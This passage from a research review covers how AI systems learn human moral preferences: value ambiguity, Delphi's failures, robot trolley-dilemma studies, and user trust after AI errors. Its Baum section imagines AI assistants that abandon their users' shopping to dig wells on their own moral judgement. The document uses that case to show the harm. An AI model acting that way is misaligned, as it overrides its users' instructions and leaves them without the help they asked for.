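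Dandekar and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they said they were extremely confident about.

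Survey answers about self-driving cars could have the same problem. Suppose a respondent says that a car should brake in its lane instead of swerving, because she doubts that it can swerve safely. A model that records this as a moral preference for staying in lane will still apply it to a car that can swerve safely.

### One choice, many explanations

Gong and Zhang's better method estimates beliefs and preferences together, but there may be no way to tell them apart without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann make a general argument for this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she values, and a planner p, which turns her values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees at most her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation. The three are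 related by

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of p and R give the same π. Suppose Maria always picks the patient who has waited longer. She may want to favor patients who have waited longer and choose accordingly, she may want to favor those who have waited less and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no values and pick the longer wait out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so no amount of data on her choices can show which is right.

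Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation fails too. Once we have described Maria's behaviour, we need only a few more words to describe a perfect planner that values doing exactly what she does, a planner that always chooses what it values least, or one that ignores values. A realistic account also has to say which of her choices are mistakes, and that takes extra information, so simplicity tends to favour the absurd accounts.

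Steinhardt and Evans show that less extreme ambiguities cause errors in practice. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treated her as rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allowed for procrastination never did. They also imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boredom predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may score lower. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right values.

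Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies only when the process that turns values and beliefs into behaviour is unknown. If that process is known, each combination of values and beliefs implies particular ratings, and the observed ratings rule out some combinations. They concede that more than one combination may still fit. Chan, Critch and Dragan are more optimistic in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), arguing that biased behaviour can help a model infer someone's values if the model represents the bias correctly.

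Both replies are right, but they assume knowledge that behaviour alone cannot provide. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning people's values requires someone to add assumptions about when people are making mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model contains such an assumption, since it treats Maria's usual answer as her preference and any departure as noise. If her usual answer comes from a bias she rejects, the model will count the bias as one of her values.

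The ambiguity is harmless in a system that only forecasts Maria's answers, because all the explanations give the same forecast. It matters when the system is meant to do what she would endorse, or when it meets situations that its data did not cover. Asking her which choices she regrets would help, but her reply is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires the assumption that people's considered statements express their values. That assumption seems reasonable, and people routinely make it about one another.

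### Fitting one model to many people

Suppose Ann cares only about waiting time, Ben only about dependants and Carla only about years of life gained. A pooled model averages their weights, so each feature gets a weight of one third. In each of the three pairs below, patient A is ahead on two features and patient B on one, and all the differences are equally large.

| Patient B is ahead on | Ann | Ben | Carla | Pooled model |
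|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | A | A | B | A |
| Dependants | A | B | A | A |
| Waiting time | B | A | A | A |

The pooled model is wrong for one person in three on every question. All three people answer consistently, so the error floor is zero, and a separate model for each person would make no errors. The pooled model's average weights describe someone who balances three considerations, which nobody in the group does.

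In this example, each person is on the losing side once. If all the questions were like the first one, the pooled model would still be right two times out of three on average, but it would be wrong for Carla every time. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are spread across people or all fall on one person.

Averaging can even go against the majority. In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's weights reflects her consistency as well as her priorities, so someone who hardly ever wavers gets larger weights. Suppose Ann and Ben lean towards patient A with sums of 0.4 each (a 60% chance of choosing A), while Carla firmly prefers B with a sum of −2 (an 88% chance of choosing B). The average is −0.4, so the pooled model picks B even though two of the three people prefer A. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same size before averaging would prevent this, but people who are nearly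 indifferent would then count as much as people who are sure.

Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each participant because people differ, and in Keswani's study the pooled model made more errors than the individual ones. But individual models need many answers from each person, which is seldom practical for a system that serves millions.

### Unfamiliar wording and cases: Delphi

Delphi, a research system that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, pooled judgements on a much larger scale. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe taking a language model with about 11 billion parameters that already specialised in common-sense questions and training it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Users could type in any action and get a short verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear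 to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general language model of the time. But the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the figure shows how well Delphi handled new cases of a familiar kind. The public then typed in over four million queries, often worded unlike anything in the collection.

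Some of Delphi's failures involved wording. Nautilus reported in *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* that it judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Other failures involved quantities. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and only $15 billion was wasteful. Probably few people would draw the line there. A person who has never considered a $15 million present can still work out that it is extravagant, whereas Delphi had to generalise from judgements about more ordinary situations.

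Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the Delphi team as admitting that the system also struggled with potentially unlawful actions. The team wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might, and the need to feed hungry children might excuse stealing. A system has to tell good excuses from bad ones, even though similar phrases can introduce both.

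In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues studied rules that people sometimes think it is fine to break, such as the rule against cutting in line. They prompted a language model to consider the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. With this prompting, the model predicted people's judgements better than seven existing models, by 6.2 points on F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses. The improvement suggests that models make some errors on unfamiliar cases because they match the wording of a case to a rule without taking the rule's purpose into account.

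Critics objected to the project itself. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that Delphi is prescriptive, though its developers call it descriptive, because a system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever data it learned from. Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples by arguing that people have not agreed on general moral principles and that scientists should not impose their own. They accept that a purely descriptive model will copy prejudices that crowdworkers share, and they want to correct it with general principles of justice. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

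### Current language models

General-purpose language models now answer moral questions without Delphi's specialised training, but wording still affects their answers. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that changes to the prompt can change how closely a model's moral choices match people's. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no". Their advice on the same dilemma could therefore reverse when the question was reworded to swap what "yes" and "no" meant.

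A different kind of error appears when a developer asks a model what it would do and takes the answer as a guide to what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) measured the gap between the two. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crime has one of four levels of seriousness, and the culprit has one of four relationships to the witness, from stranger to family member. The researchers asked six language models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

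The models predicted that people would report the culprit in about half of the cases, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their explanations of these predictions used more words about loyalty. But the models judged reporting to be right in over 90% of cases and chose to report about as often, with explanations that referred more to fairness and care. Their predictions and their own choices differ by about 40 percentage points in the rate of reporting, so a model's choice must contradict its prediction in at least about 40% of cases.

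The models use loyalty when they predict what people do, so this is not a failure to learn about it. The study suggests that the later stages of training, which steer models towards approved answers, may be part of the cause. Its comparison of differently trained versions of OLMo, an open model, gives this some support, although the effect also varied with model size.

The study can't show how accurate the predictions are, because its four annotators judged whether each crime should be reported rather than whether people would report it. They judged 80 of the scenarios and agreed unanimously in only 61% of cases. The models' predictions correlated with the annotators' answers but differed from them by about 23 percentage points on average. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

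Whether the models' own choices are errors depends on whether the comparison is with what people would do or with what they think is right. If Maria would stay silent about her brother's burglary but thinks she ought to report it, a model that chooses to report it matches her principles but not her behaviour. If she believes that loyalty to her brother comes first, the model gets both wrong. The study notes that people in many cultures see duties to family as moral duties, so a model that always favours reporting will misjudge some populations more than others.

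## What moral choices do people expect from machines?

Suppose a model predicts every choice Maria would make between two kidney patients, and a hospital lets it choose on her behalf. She may still object to its choices, because the kidney surveys recorded which patient she would pick, and she may think a machine should pick differently. For example, she might pass over the patient who has waited longest when another would gain many more years of life, yet want an algorithm to keep to the waiting list. She would then object whenever the model made the same exceptions she would.

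A value fork is a difference between the moral standards people apply to a machine and those they apply to a human in the same situation. Collecting more of Maria's own choices won't help where there is a value fork, because the model already predicts those choices correctly. Psychologists have looked for value forks since 2015, often using the same story about a mine, with conflicting results.

### The runaway mine train

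In the story, a repairman is inspecting a railway switch in a coal mine when he sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill them. If he flips the switch, the train will slow down safely on a side rail, but it will kill a single miner working there with a headset on. Other participants read the same story with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman.

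Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, used this kind of dilemma in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many. They also blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

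The finding about blame has better evidence than the finding about what people expect. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, distinguish norm judgements, which concern what an agent may or should do, from blame judgements, which people make once they know what the agent did. They reanalysed the norm judgements of 127 people from the first 2015 experiment. Of those who read about the robot, 73.5% thought it was permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% of those who read about the human. A gap this large could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p = 0.36). They also mention unpublished American replications in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

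Komatsu and colleagues then ran the switch story in Japan, where 64.7% thought it was permissible for the robot to intervene and 54.8% thought it was permissible for the human. In a second experiment, they gave Japanese and American participants a harsher story, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops coal onto the track, but a worker will fall through with the coal and die. The Japanese participants were again more permissive towards the robot (50.6%, against 39.7% for the human), but the Americans were not (54.8% against 56.8%).

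Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. Participants marked it on a slider from no blame at all to the most blame possible, and these are the average scores for the chute story:

| What the agent did | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chute and killed one worker | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Left it shut and let four miners die | 23.7 | 14.3 |

People blamed the robot more than the human only when it did nothing. This gap was not significant in the American sample alone. It was clearer among people who thought opening the chute was permissible and then read that the agent had left it shut. In both countries, these people blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

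Participants still blamed the robot that did nothing far less than the robot that opened the chute, even though about half of them thought opening it was permissible. People's views on what a machine may do are therefore a poor guide to what they will blame it for. A designer who wanted to avoid blame would build a robot that leaves the chute shut.

Komatsu and colleagues also excluded anyone who denied that a robot could be a moral agent or who shifted the blame to its designers. This removed 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese in the robot groups, so the blame gap describes only people who were willing to blame a robot.

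The gap can also depend on small details. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz found it for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. They also report that it can disappear when the story emphasises the victims, even though the deaths are the same. For example, the story can say that the robot decides to "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than that it decides to switch the train "onto the side rail".

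### Visible designers

Someone has to build and program the robot in the mine, but the original story does not mention them. Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether mentioning them matters in *The Alignment Target Problem*. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the switch story. Two were the familiar versions, one about a repairman and one about a robot. A third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth asked whether the engineers should program the robot to divert the train.

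| Who the participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The 5.6-point difference between the repairman and the robot in the last column was not significant (p = 0.143), but people may still hold the two to different standards. With about 250 people per version, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point gap in the same direction to a small gap in the opposite direction.

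The share of people who said the robot should divert the train was 10.4 points lower when the engineers were mentioned (p = 0.008). The share who said the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower than for the robot with no engineers mentioned (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules when they can see that humans designed a machine. The evidence is weaker for comparisons with the repairman. Neither the programmed robot (p = 0.233) nor the engineers (p = 0.058) differed significantly from him on what the agent should do. On permissibility, the programmed robot differed significantly from him (p = 0.027), and the result for the engineers was borderline (p = 0.050).

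Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but object when engineers make it a standing rule, or they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Chen and Xie sorted participants' written reasons with the help of a language model, and the results suggest that each explanation fits a different version of the story. The objection that robots should not make life-and-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of answers about the robot, 12.4% of answers about the programmed robot, and 5.6% of answers about the engineers. It may therefore explain part of the lower approval for the programmed robot, but not the lower approval for the engineers. Participants judging the engineers more often distinguished killing from letting die (12.0%, against 7.2% for either robot). This analysis was exploratory, and the differences amount to about a dozen people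 in each group.

The experiment suggests three standards for a system that allocates kidneys: which patient a doctor ought to choose, which patient a program ought to choose, and which patient the programmers ought to make it choose. A model fitted to people's own choices is closest to the first. But the third may matter most once something goes wrong, since journalists and courts will want to know who designed the system. A hospital that had tested public opinion only with stories that didn't mention the machine's designers might then find less approval than it expected.

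Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. They suggest that people may judge explicit rules more strictly because the designers seem to have more control over them. If so, a learned model of moral preferences might attract less criticism than the same policy written by hand, but nobody has tested this with their scenario.

### Rescues where the agent has to act

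In the mine dilemma, doing nothing saves fewer people than acting. Someone who blames a robot for leaving the switch alone may therefore think that robots should save the greater number, or may just see no use in a robot that does nothing in an emergency. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) separated these possibilities with a story in which the agent has to rescue someone.

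Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue only the fisherman or the two motorboaters. If people think robots should simply save as many lives as possible, they would approve of a robot that rescues the motorboaters.

People judged a robot and a human lifeguard differently. In the first of eight studies by Sundvall and colleagues, which had 3,752 participants in total, 216 Finnish speakers rated a rescue decision on a seven-point scale. Approval of the robot was about one point higher when it rescued an innocent fisherman than when it rescued the two people who had caused the accident. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not significant. The difference between these two gaps was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The pattern also appeared in a web survey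 of about 19,000 people. It reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, and people then preferred the robot to save more lives.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people expect robots to follow the moral norm that stands out in a situation, and judge robots most harshly, relative to humans, for breaking it. The norm is to protect the innocent in the boat accident, and to save the greater number when nobody is more to blame than anyone else. On this view, people in the mine studies wanted the robot to do what the situation seemed to require, rather than to be utilitarian (aim for the best total outcome) as such, and they gave the human more leeway.

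People did not judge robots more harshly in every study. In one, 446 people judged a lifeguard's choice between rescuing one fisherman and one drunk motorboater. They strongly preferred rescuing the fisherman, but whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot made no significant difference. This suggests that people are not always stricter with robots that break an obvious norm.

### Dividing money and scarce resources

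Many machines already help to divide money or other resources. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied two games with 2,658 people from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first game, one player decides how to split £10 with a second player, who has no say. Some participants judged splits made by a person, while others judged the same splits made by a language model to which the person had delegated the task.

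Each of the 1,153 participants in this first experiment rated all eleven splits, from giving away nothing to giving away everything. They earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people think others find appropriate, which may differ from their own views. Participants rated the splits less appropriate when the language model made them, although the most common response stayed the same. People seem to agree on which split is fair whoever makes it, but to be less comfortable when a machine does.

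In the second game, the other player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. But they considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people apply different norms to machines that divide resources but don't object to machines that enforce fairness.

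*The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (Kneer and Viehoff, 2025) reports a more direct value fork, meaning a difference between what people want from AI and what they want from humans. According to Chen and Xie, it found that when resources were scarce, people wanted an AI system to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare more often than they wanted a human to. This is the opposite of what the early mine train results seemed to suggest, and it is more relevant to kidney allocation. Giving a kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life maximises welfare, while a lottery or a waiting list gives more weight to fairness. If the result carries over, some people who would choose the younger patient would object to an algorithm that did the same. The algorithm in the kidney exchange study, which broke ties in favour of young and healthy patients, could then match its respondents' own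 choices without making the choices they want from an algorithm.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement about the mine train disappears when norms and blame are considered separately. Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, so their results can't contradict the finding that people blame robots more for inaction. They cite a later paper by Malle and colleagues, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), which found similar norms for humans and robots across thirteen studies. The main difference was that people blamed humans less for doing nothing. The 2015 claim about expectations, however, has held up badly, at least in the United States.

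People can give different answers even to two questions about norms. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it, and 43 said that it was permissible but that the agent should not do it. Together they made up 13% of the sample, which is larger than most of the differences between the versions. Chen and Xie also described the choice as directing the train toward the single miner, which is close to the phrase that can remove the blame gap. Their wording may therefore have made a difference between the repairman and the robot harder to find.

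The date is a less convincing explanation, although Americans had far more experience of AI in 2025 than in 2015 and their expectations might well have changed. Komatsu and colleagues had already found no difference in norms among Americans by 2021, before the public had access to ChatGPT. Familiarity with AI also made no detectable difference to the answers in Chen and Xie's experiment. Country seems to matter more, since the Japanese participants were more permissive towards the robot in both stories.

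The type of dilemma probably matters most. Chen and Xie report Kneer and Viehoff's view that value forks are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people favour saving the greater number whether a human or a machine decides. Chen and Xie also cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, on cases where the agent has to use the victim as a means of saving the others. In these cases, more people thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should.

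People don't always judge machines more strictly than humans. Sundvall and colleagues describe an experiment by Malle and others in which a human pilot or an AI system was ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. This may be because a soldier's duty to obey seems to apply less to a machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no difference in how much people blamed humans and machines for breaking norms.

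Together, these studies give no general rule, such as "machines should be more utilitarian", that a developer could add to a model of human choices. It is safer to ask people about the machine directly. A survey can ask Maria which patient the hospital's program should choose, rather than which patient she would choose, and tell her that the hospital will decide how to program it. This takes no more work than asking the usual question. Developers would still need to test the approach in each setting, since people's answers about allocating kidneys may not apply to self-driving cars.

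### What people would say outside a story

Almost all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written stories that people judge in a few minutes. Malle and Scheutz defend the method by arguing that live experiments with life-and-death decisions are not feasible. But readers of a vignette learn exactly what the robot recognised and what would have happened otherwise, whereas an onlooker at a mine would just see a robot flip a switch and a man die. Chen and Xie add that text can't reproduce a robot's voice, body or way of interacting, which other studies have found to affect moral judgements. Their yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly people felt.

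Participants also judge as bystanders, and users may want something different. Niszczota and Antoniou cite Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), who found that people agreed a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that saved more lives, but were unwilling to own such a car. A car could therefore follow the standard the public endorses and still dismay the person inside it.

Experiments with real money are closer to real encounters, at least when the stakes are small. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes one in which people completed tasks and either a person or an algorithm decided how much they earned. Most participants (64%) preferred the algorithm, yet they were generally happier with the decisions that people made. They accepted an AI decision that went against their own interests if it followed some principle of fairness, but reacted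 very badly if it followed none. Asking people in advance who should decide may therefore reveal little about how satisfied they will be with the result. Vignette studies like the mine train ones measure neither this preference nor this satisfaction, because participants never have to live with the decision.

### Good deeds that nobody asked for

Even a machine that meets everyone's moral standards can fail its users. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and developers build it into all AI assistants. The theory holds that an agent without moral standing of its own must always help those in greatest need before it runs errands for the comparatively well-off. A family sends its assistant to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. Assistants all over the world have abandoned their errands to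 dig wells, distribute medicine and weave mosquito nets.

By stipulation, the assistant has made no moral mistake, and the Joneses agree with the theory it follows. A model of their moral judgements could have predicted that they would approve of mosquito nets, but they still have no groceries. Baum uses the case to argue that morality is only one source of legitimate demands on a machine, alongside the law, social expectations and what the user intended. Even if people resolved every moral disagreement, they would still have to decide how to weigh these demands against each other. Baum leaves open whether morality should always take priority.

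The theory in the story also contains a value fork. Its demand applies to agents that lack moral standing, so the case gives no reason to think Mr Jones would do wrong by going to the shop himself. A model trained to copy how the family spends its own Saturdays would have bought the groceries as the users asked, while one that applied the special standard for machines would not.

An assistant should sometimes depart from its errand. In another of Baum's cases, a household robot on its way to buy groceries sees a child about to be hit by a bus. It pushes a bystander aside, at some risk of breaking his rib, saves the child, and then goes on to the shop. Even the bystander applauds. Both this robot and the Joneses' assistant depart from their instructions for a moral reason, but the robot does so briefly, in an emergency, and for a reason that almost any user would have accepted if there had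 been time to ask. The Joneses' assistant had plenty of time to ask them before it gave up their shopping for good.

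## What does one mistake make users believe about a machine's ability?

A machine will sometimes fall short of whatever standard people hold it to, and they then have to decide whether to rely on it again. Suppose Maria sees the hospital's program pass over the patient she would have chosen. She has seen one choice out of the thousands it may make, and has to guess from that one how good the others are. Most research on how people make this guess uses forecasts, maths problems and chatbots rather than moral choices.

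### Algorithm aversion

Simple statistical formulas usually predict outcomes better than experts do, but people often prefer the expert. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested whether it grows when people watch an algorithm make mistakes. Across five studies with 2,367 participants, the task was either to forecast how well MBA students had done (three studies) or to rank US states by their number of airline passengers (two studies).

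In four of the studies, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. Others saw the same feedback for a human forecaster (usually themselves), for both, or for neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's. The model was the better choice every time, since the human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90–97% more in those about airline passengers.

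In all four studies, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Most people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but even they chose it less often than people who hadn't watched it. That difference was significant in three of the four studies. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.5 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

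Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was about 6 in 50. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer. Their mistake was to switch to a forecaster with almost twice as much error. The studies can't isolate the effect of a single mistake, because participants watched 10 or 15 forecasts of varying quality and no group saw a model that made no mistakes.

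A machine's mistakes may count for more partly because people expect it to repeat them. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes.

Later work shows that algorithm aversion is far from universal. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite studies in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, and others in which they trusted automation too much. According to their review, reliance depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether they hear it described as a novice or an expert. Dietvorst, Simmons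 and Massey (2016) qualified their own original finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

### Easy mistakes and hard mistakes

The 2015 studies compared people who had seen a model's forecasts with people who hadn't, but did not vary which cases the model got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that which cases a model gets wrong matters a great deal. When a person fails at something most people find easy, we conclude that they aren't very able. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that users judge machines the same way because of "human projection", the assumption that what is easy, hard or similar for humans is also easy, hard or similar for an AI system.

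In their model, the user thinks of the machine as having a single level of ability and of each task as having a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard. Test designers make similar assumptions when they estimate students' proficiency from exam answers. Projection enters through the difficulty that the user assigns to a task:

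$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

Here δ^H is how difficult the task is for humans, δ^A is how difficult it really is for the AI system, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. A user with λ = 1 judges the machine entirely by how difficult the task is for humans.

In this invented example, a user thinks a machine is equally likely to be good or poor. She believes a good machine fails 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, while a poor machine fails 30% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. After one failure, the chance that the machine is good is the good machine's failure rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For an easy case, that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%.

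| The failed case | Good machine's failure rate | Poor machine's failure rate | Chance that the machine is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for humans | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Hard for humans | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Any case, if human difficulty is irrelevant | 10% | 45% | 18% |

If the last row describes how machines really fail, a user who projects will be too pessimistic after an easy failure and too optimistic after a hard one. Her pessimism also fades slowly. Each success on an easy case multiplies the odds that the machine is good by only 98/70, or 1.4, so she needs about eight successes to return to even odds. With the rates in the last row, about three would be enough. If she stops using the machine after its first easy mistake, she won't see any of these successes. Dreyfuss and Raux make the same point about companies, which can keep a low opinion of AI indefinitely if they never use it.

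### How strongly people project

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school assessment. Online participants got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans. Newer systems may perform very differently, but the experiment depends only on ChatGPT's pattern of failures being unlike a human's.

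Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers. They gave it about a 90% chance of success on the problems people found easiest and 65% on the problems people found hardest. Its actual success rate was about 80% on both. A separate group predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and the chance of success they predicted fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

Participants then learned how ChatGPT (or the person) had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. As expected, they lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, but the effect was modest. The fitted estimates imply that failing a typical easy problem lowered confidence in ChatGPT about 5 percentage points more than failing a typical hard one, and lowered confidence in a person about 11 points more. For ChatGPT, difficulty mattered more after a success, with a hard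 success raising confidence about 13 points more than an easy one. Projection may therefore make people overconfident after an impressive answer more than it puts them off after a silly mistake.

Users usually know little about how an AI system works, so assuming that it resembles a person may be a sensible starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection a bias. Someone who learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false assumption but would need many more observations.

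### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

People can also project human ideas of similarity onto a machine. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers parents' questions by matching them to a library of human-checked answers. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, and neither does one about the best brand of baby food. But a person might conceivably mistake the question for one about installation, while hardly anyone would think it was about baby food.

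Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw useless answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw unreasonable ones.

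Trust fell 75% further after the unreasonable answers. At the end, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot link, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. That difference was only just significant and amounts to roughly 15 people versus 6, so the choice of link is better evidence.

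In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers could give more weight in training to the mistakes that most damage trust. This would help if it made those mistakes rarer, but if it only made them look more reasonable, users would trust the chatbot more without getting better answers, and might find its errors harder to notice.

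### Presenting the machine as less human

If users project because a machine seems human, a less human-like presentation should reduce the effect. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI system solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Someone who projects fully will never settle on that policy, because once she sees the AI beat people on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability and must also beat them on easy ones.

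For some participants, the AI system was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. For others, it was a "black box" with no human features. Each participant assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether the answer was right. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black box group (p = 0.016). The share who chose the best policy was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black box group.

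These figures come from only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but the share of people who chose the best policy didn't rise, apparently because many had misjudged which problems were hard for humans. The black box also lowered participants' expectations of the AI in general, which explains part of the drop in over-adoption, but the drop remained significant after adjusting for those expectations. The experiment was set up to detect too much reliance rather than too little, so it doesn't show whether a plainer presentation would make people more forgiving of a silly mistake.

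### When easy errors made little difference

The study by Anthis and colleagues is the main evidence against a large effect of mistakes on easy tasks. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex ones for the other half. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

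More errors meant lower bids, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

This result and that of the maths experiment are both consistent with a small effect. If an easy failure lowers the estimated chance of success by 5 percentage points more than a hard one does, it should lower the value of a 50-cent reward by about 2.5 cents more. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, twice as large. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and most participants in the diagram study saw several failures.

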